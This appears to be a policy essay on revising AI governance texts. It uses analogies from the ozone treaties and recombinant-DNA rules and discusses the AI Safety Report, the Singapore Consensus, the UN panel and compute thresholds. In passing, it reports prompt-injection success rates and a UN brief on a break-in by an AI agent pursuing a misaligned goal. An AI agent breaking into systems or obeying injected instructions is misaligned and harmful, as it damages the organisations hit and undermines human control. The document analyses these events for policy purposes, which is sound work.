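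When diplomats signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, scientists still disagreed about what caused the ozone hole over Antarctica. Aircraft measurements that season pointed to chlorine from CFCs, and in 1988 an international panel reported ozone losses over the northern hemisphere too. The cuts agreed in 1987 were far too small, but the diplomats had limited the right chemicals without having to agree on how ozone was being destroyed.

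The protocol required a review in 1990 and at least every four years after that, with panels of experts meeting beforehand. Any country could also call an extra meeting if a third of the others supported it. Governments could "adjust" the limits on chemicals already listed. They had to seek consensus first, but if that failed, a two-thirds majority could bind even the countries that had voted against. Under the 1987 rules, that majority also had to represent at least half of total consumption. Since the London changes, it has had to include majorities of both developing and industrialised countries. In practice, governments have agreed on adjustments without a vote.

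To add a chemical to the Montreal Protocol, the parties need an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. The London meeting in June 1990 produced both adjustments to existing limits, which took effect in March 1991, and an amendment, which took effect in August 1992. An AI agreement could copy this division, with a fast procedure for changing numbers and a slower one for changing the list of hazards. But members would then have to use the slower procedure when a prediction was wrong about the kind of hazard. Industry replaced some CFCs with hydrofluorocarbons, which don't deplete the ozone layer but do warm the climate, and governments didn't agree to limit them under the protocol until 2016.

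The protocol also had advantages that an AI agreement would lack. Few companies made CFCs, officials could count the tonnes, and substitutes arrived sooner than many had expected. According to Finke, no country has withdrawn from it.

### Loosening the rules on recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different species, producing recombinant DNA. Some feared that a gut bacterium carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape from a laboratory and spread cancer. In July 1974, eleven scientists led by Paul Berg asked their colleagues to postpone the most worrying experiments. About 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975. They agreed to resume most of the work with precautions matched to the estimated danger. The standards would start strict and be adjusted as knowledge improved.

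The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of the research, issued guidelines in June 1976. It set four levels of laboratory containment, required weakened bacteria for some experiments and banned others. It relaxed the guidelines in December 1978, and again in 1980 and 1982. By then most experiments were exempt or needed only basic precautions.

Nobody had fallen ill from an escaped recombinant organism, but this was weak evidence of safety because precautions were in place. Experiments that tried to produce the harm were more informative. Wallace Rowe, Malcolm Martin and their colleagues at NIH put DNA from a mouse tumour virus into *E. coli*, the usual laboratory bacterium, and gave the bacteria to mice. Most of the tests caused no infection, and the copied DNA was far less infectious than the virus. Specialists at a 1977 workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts, reviewed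 the evidence on the laboratory strain, which survives poorly in the human gut. They concluded that inserting DNA wouldn't turn it into an epidemic germ.

Critics attacked the guidelines from both sides. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, later regretted it and thought the rules were a waste of effort. The historian Susan Wright argued that the specialists had narrowed the question to whether one weakened strain could cause an epidemic, and paid less attention to laboratory workers and other organisms. NIH was also regulating research it funded, and the guidelines were voluntary for companies. The organisers of Asilomar had set aside deliberate misuse, although the Soviet Union was starting a secret programme to apply genetic engineering to weapons.

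Outsiders gained a role in the reviews partly by insisting on one. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted some experiments at its universities while a panel of residents studied the matter. The panel let the work go ahead with extra safeguards. NIH later added public members to its advisory committee, invited comments on proposed changes, and published volumes of letters and documents that showed its reasons. The committee outlasted most of the original restrictions, and in the 1980s it took on gene therapy, which had hardly come up at Asilomar.

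Reviewers could therefore ask anyone who wants to loosen an AI rule for a test that would probably have revealed the danger if it existed. For the hospitals, this means letting a capable agent attack a copy of the network that lacks the safeguard, rather than counting months without an incident while the safeguard is in place.

### An annual report that couldn't wait a year

The main international bodies on AI update summaries of the evidence, which is easier than revising rules. Governments at the 2023 Bletchley summit commissioned what became the International AI Safety Report, which summarises research but doesn't recommend policies.

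| Date | Edition | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Interim report | First summary, in time for the Seoul summit |
| January 2025 | First full report | Covered a wide range of risks, including bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects |
| October 2025 | First Key Update | New evidence on AI capabilities and the risks they create |
| November 2025 | Second Key Update | New evidence on safeguards and on how companies manage risk |
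| February 2026 | Second full report | Narrower scope, with more specific scenarios and forecasts |

The chair and lead writers explained the first update in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2025). "Reasoning" models, which work through a problem step by step, were new in January, and by October millions of people used them daily. In that time, the best score on FrontierMath rose from about 10% to 25%. Three companies added safeguards because they couldn't rule out that their new models would help someone make biological weapons.

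*Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) mostly concerned defences. It reported that the number of companies with safety frameworks had more than doubled during the year, to at least 12, but that attackers who hid malicious instructions in a model's input still succeeded about half the time if they had ten attempts. AAP's *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released* quotes Bengio on the aim of giving decision-makers timely updates before the next full report.

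Even the new edition aged quickly. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. By Todd's account, AI passed the three-hour mark in April, at a success rate of 80%. The two figures may not use the same standard, but a minister relying on the report's February figure in May would have had a badly outdated idea of what agents could do.

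The second report left out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects in order to concentrate on risks from the most advanced AI and to complement a new scientific panel at the United Nations. A footnote mentions the omission, but readers may miss it, just as readers of the climate panel's sea-level projections overlooked caveats outside the main figures. A list of dropped topics beside the list of new developments would be harder to miss.

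The report can change quickly partly because no government has to approve it. Experts nominated by governments give technical feedback, but the writers decide what to publish. The IPCC, by contrast, has produced only six full assessments since 1988. According to Bommasani, governments edit the IPCC's summary for policymakers line by line, and its scientists can veto changes that misrepresent the science. Afterwards, governments aren't supposed to reopen the summary in climate negotiations. Skipping government approval makes the AI report faster, but it means the report doesn't get that commitment. The report lists 29 countries as having nominated advisers for the second edition, and the United States, home to most of the leading AI companies, isn't one of them.

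### What changed in the Singapore Consensus

The Singapore Consensus is narrower because it lists priorities for technical research on AI safety. Song, Xue and colleagues (2025) set out the first version in *Singapore Consensus*, and Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) revised it after a second meeting.

| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Meeting | One day in April; participants from 11 countries | Two days in May; participants from 13 countries |
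| Main parts | Assessing risks, developing safer systems, controlling systems in use | The same three, plus making society more resilient |
| Societal resilience | One subsection of the part on control | A separate part, including responses to incidents |
| Headings on risk assessment | Seven, including measurement science and dangerous capabilities | Five, with neither of those two |
| Description of risk thresholds | "Useful markers for further intervention" | "Early warnings or red lines" |
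| Description of existing science | Doesn't "fully cover all risks" | Doesn't "adequately cover some severe risks" |
| New material | None, as the first edition | Priorities for each policy area, and ten principles for managing AI agents |

The new part on resilience is a good example of learning from an error. Misuse and malfunctions had increased during the year, and the participants concluded that prevention alone was not enough. The principles for agents include giving each agent as little access as possible, keeping its actions traceable, and making sure people can interrupt it. These principles don't depend on a forecast of when agents will become dangerous.

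Other changes are harder to trace. The 2026 edition begins with a list of key updates, but these are all additions. A reader who wonders why measurement science lost its heading has to compare the editions and guess whether the experts lost interest in it or merely moved it. The new edition also contains predictions with rough dates, such as a warning that a major biological attack using AI may be possible "within months or years". The next reviewers should check these predictions before writing new ones.

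For both editions, a small committee oversaw a draft, the organisers sent it to all participants, and the writers revised it after several rounds of comments. They aimed to include points of "broad consensus". Their account of the process mentions neither a vote nor a way to record dissent, so outsiders can't tell whether 95% of the participants supported a priority or 60% did and the rest didn't object. The Delphi study of AI risks used a numerical test for consensus, so readers can judge the level of agreement much better.

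Bommasani's proposal that the NeurIPS conference lead scientific consensus on AI policy could fill this gap. He argues that the International AI Safety Report gathers evidence, but that finding out what scientists agree on is a separate job. He suggests starting with a working group that meets all year, a special track for papers, and debates with surveys before and after. One subject would be which tests of AI models deserve trust. Over 16,000 people attended NeurIPS in person in 2024, so it can reach more scientists than a committee can.

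Some AI researchers think a scientific conference should stay out of policy, and others think the field is too divided to agree. Bommasani replies that climate scientists were divided too, and that people who disagree can still agree on how to reduce an uncertainty. Industry's influence may be a greater worry, since the conference depends heavily on AI companies for money. He thinks disclosing conflicts of interest can manage this. Disclosure would help, but the surveys should also report academics' and company employees' answers separately.

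He also warns that parallel efforts can fragment a consensus. The present bodies also aren't fully independent of one another, because some of the same people run them. Yoshua Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report, co-chairs the UN panel and sits on the Singapore committee. This overlap helps the bodies divide the work, but a government that hears the same warning from all three shouldn't count it as three independent findings.

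### A UN panel with fixed dates and faster briefs

The UN General Assembly established the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. Its 40 members publish reports on a fixed schedule and shorter pieces on urgent subjects. Their first report came out on 1 July 2026, days before governments met in Geneva to discuss AI. It covers seven areas, from AI science and the economy to human rights and child safety, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). The next annual report is due in time for a meeting in New York in May 2027, according to the panel's *Preliminary Report* page.

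The panel examined the Hugging Face break-in before then, in a brief published on 21 September, about two months after the event. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026) describes three conditions that combined in this case: a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it, and an environment that allowed it. The panel separated what had happened from what more capable agents might do. It didn't predict a severe loss of control, but it refused to treat the uncertainty as a sign that AI would stay controllable.

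That is a sensible format for a review after a surprise, because readers can still use the findings about the incident even if the panel's concerns about the future prove wrong. The panel had to publish an unedited version to have it ready for a gathering of world leaders, but an edited version published after the gathering would have been less useful.

The panel issued a second brief in November, before a summit in Barbados. No accident prompted this one. Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026) reports the panel's advice that countries can adapt existing models or build narrow ones instead of trying to build the most advanced. The panel plans briefs on "emerging or fast-moving issues", which leaves the choice of subject largely to its members. A list of events that always lead to a brief, such as any break-in by AI agents at another organisation, would make it harder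 for members to avoid an embarrassing case.

### Changing a number in a law

A scientific panel can revise its findings at any time, but companies have to obey a law until somebody with the authority changes it. Many AI laws apply only to models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. Its developer must then test it for dangers, reduce the risks and report serious incidents.

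A fixed computing threshold goes out of date in both directions. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, the rate that Anthropic's policy treats as normal, then after two years developers can match a model that once took 10^25 calculations with about a ninth as many. The new model falls below the threshold although it is just as capable. Developers also use more computing power every year, so more models exceed the threshold, including many that are no longer especially advanced.

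Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, therefore advise lawmakers to make it possible to replace the measure as well as the number. They recommend using computing power at most as a first filter, followed by a closer look at what a model can do and how many people use it. But a company can test a finished model only after training it, and can count its users only after releasing it, so a rule about how to train a model safely can't depend on either measure. The company can estimate the computing power before training starts.

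They also warn against letting companies decide for themselves whether a law covers them, because many companies didn't comply with an earlier New York law. Outsiders should be able to check the measure. The report's revision is a good model for explaining changes. Its writers published a draft in March 2025, received more than 60 responses, and described the main criticisms and their changes in the final version that June.

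The European Commission, the EU's executive, can change the EU's threshold faster than a new law could, by issuing a "delegated act". The act takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object within three months, which they can extend to six. Algorithms would improve by a factor of only about 1.7 in those six months, so the procedure is fast enough if the Commission starts it in time. The AI Act gave the Commission this power for five years from August 2024, and the power renews automatically unless the Parliament or the governments oppose the renewal.

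The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, using criteria such as its test results or number of business users, and a panel of independent scientists can alert the Commission to such a model. The scientists can therefore still raise an alert after an error of kind, such as if computing power turns out to be the wrong thing to measure. Companies can argue that a model above the threshold doesn't pose systemic risk.

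California chose a slower way to update its 2025 law on advanced AI, which uses a threshold of 10^26 calculations. From 2027, a state department must recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions, but only the legislature can change them. This keeps control with elected representatives and gives companies more warning. The risk is that a good recommendation will have to wait until legislators have time for it.

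### When should a limit on AI end?

A group that restricts AI development also has to decide what conditions would let it lift the restrictions. Finke imagines an agreement between NATO countries and China that caps the computing power anyone may use to train a model. He compares several conditions for raising the cap, judging how accurately each reflects the danger and how easily the parties could check whether it has been met.

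| Condition for loosening | Accuracy | Ease of checking | Main problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed date | Low | High | Companies can prepare to race ahead when the limit ends |
| No recent AI incidents | Medium | High | Someone could stage an incident, and a quiet period under the cap says little about life without it |
| Enough progress in safety research and preparedness | High | Medium | The parties have to define "enough" |
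| A single global AI project | Medium | High | Countries would need exceptional trust in it |
| An emergency that lets one country leave | Low | Low | Others may reject its reasons, as many did when North Korea left the nuclear non-proliferation treaty |

No treaty in Finke's survey lists achievements that would end it. He proposes a five-year agreement in which a new organisation works out the conditions for loosening the cap while it is in force. The ozone treaties put research before limits, but Finke reverses that order because AI changes much faster than the ozone layer. If the countries can't agree on the conditions after five years, they may extend the agreement by two years or end it. A country could also leave with four months' notice. The fastest construction of a major AI data centre has taken about that long, so members would have time to respond to an outsider that was catching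 up.

A weakness of the proposal is that the cap lapses if members disagree after five years and can't agree on an extension either. A country that wants the cap gone only has to refuse every proposal. If the cap instead stayed until everyone agreed to raise it, a country that never wants it raised would have the same power. Finke mentions letting a subset of members decide, which would help with both problems. Members could also lower the stakes by having the cap rise by a small, fixed amount if they reach no decision.

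The cap would become less restrictive over time even if nobody changed it. If algorithms kept tripling in efficiency every year, then after five years developers could do as much with the permitted computing power as would have taken 3^5 = 243 times as much at the start. Progress might be slower under a cap, because researchers also need computing power for experiments, but a cap meant to hold AI at a constant level would still have to fall over time. Finke expects some improvement and doesn't present the cap as a complete pause, but five years is still a long time to leave it unchanged.

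### How often should the text change?

Frequent revision forces companies to retrain staff and change contracts, makes regulators learn new rules, and leads people to start ignoring a text that they expect to change again soon. Anthropic published nine versions of its safety policy in under three years, and outsiders had to work out each time which promises still stood. But an annual text that takes two months to edit is 14 months out of date just before its replacement appears, and an indicator that doubles every six months grows fivefold in that time.

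A simple model shows how the two costs balance. Let *K* be the cost of one revision, *T* the number of months between revisions, and *c* the amount by which the monthly cost of using an outdated text grows each month. Then:

average monthly cost = *K*/*T* + *c* × *T*/2

The cost is lowest when *T* is the square root of 2*K*/*c*. In this invented example, *K*, the cost to the hospitals of a revision, is £900,000 and *c* is £50,000.

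| Months between revisions | Cost of revising, per month | Cost of outdated text, per month | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | £300,000 | £75,000 | £375,000 |
| 6 | £150,000 | £150,000 | £300,000 |
| 12 | £75,000 | £300,000 | £375,000 |

The best interval here is six months. If AI began to change twice as fast, so that *c* doubled, the best interval would fall only to about four months, because each revision would still cost the same. The hospitals would gain more from making revisions cheaper. Updating only the facts about what AI agents can do might cost £100,000, since nobody has to change any equipment, so it would be best done every two months. Changing the hospitals' duties might cost £3.6 million, so once a year would be often enough.

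So the facts, the trigger levels and the duties should have different timetables. The hospitals could update the facts every two months, check the triggers after each update, and normally change duties once a year with six months' notice. A serious incident could lead to an immediate temporary duty, which would lapse after a year unless two-thirds of the hospitals voted to keep it.

Each version also needs a number, a date and a short record of what the hospitals added, removed or reworded, with the reason for each change and the result of the vote. A hospital that bought equipment under version 4 can then show that it followed the rules at the time. If the hospitals remove a safeguard because an AI agent failed to break in without it, a later reviewer can see which agent they tested and repeat the test with a newer one.
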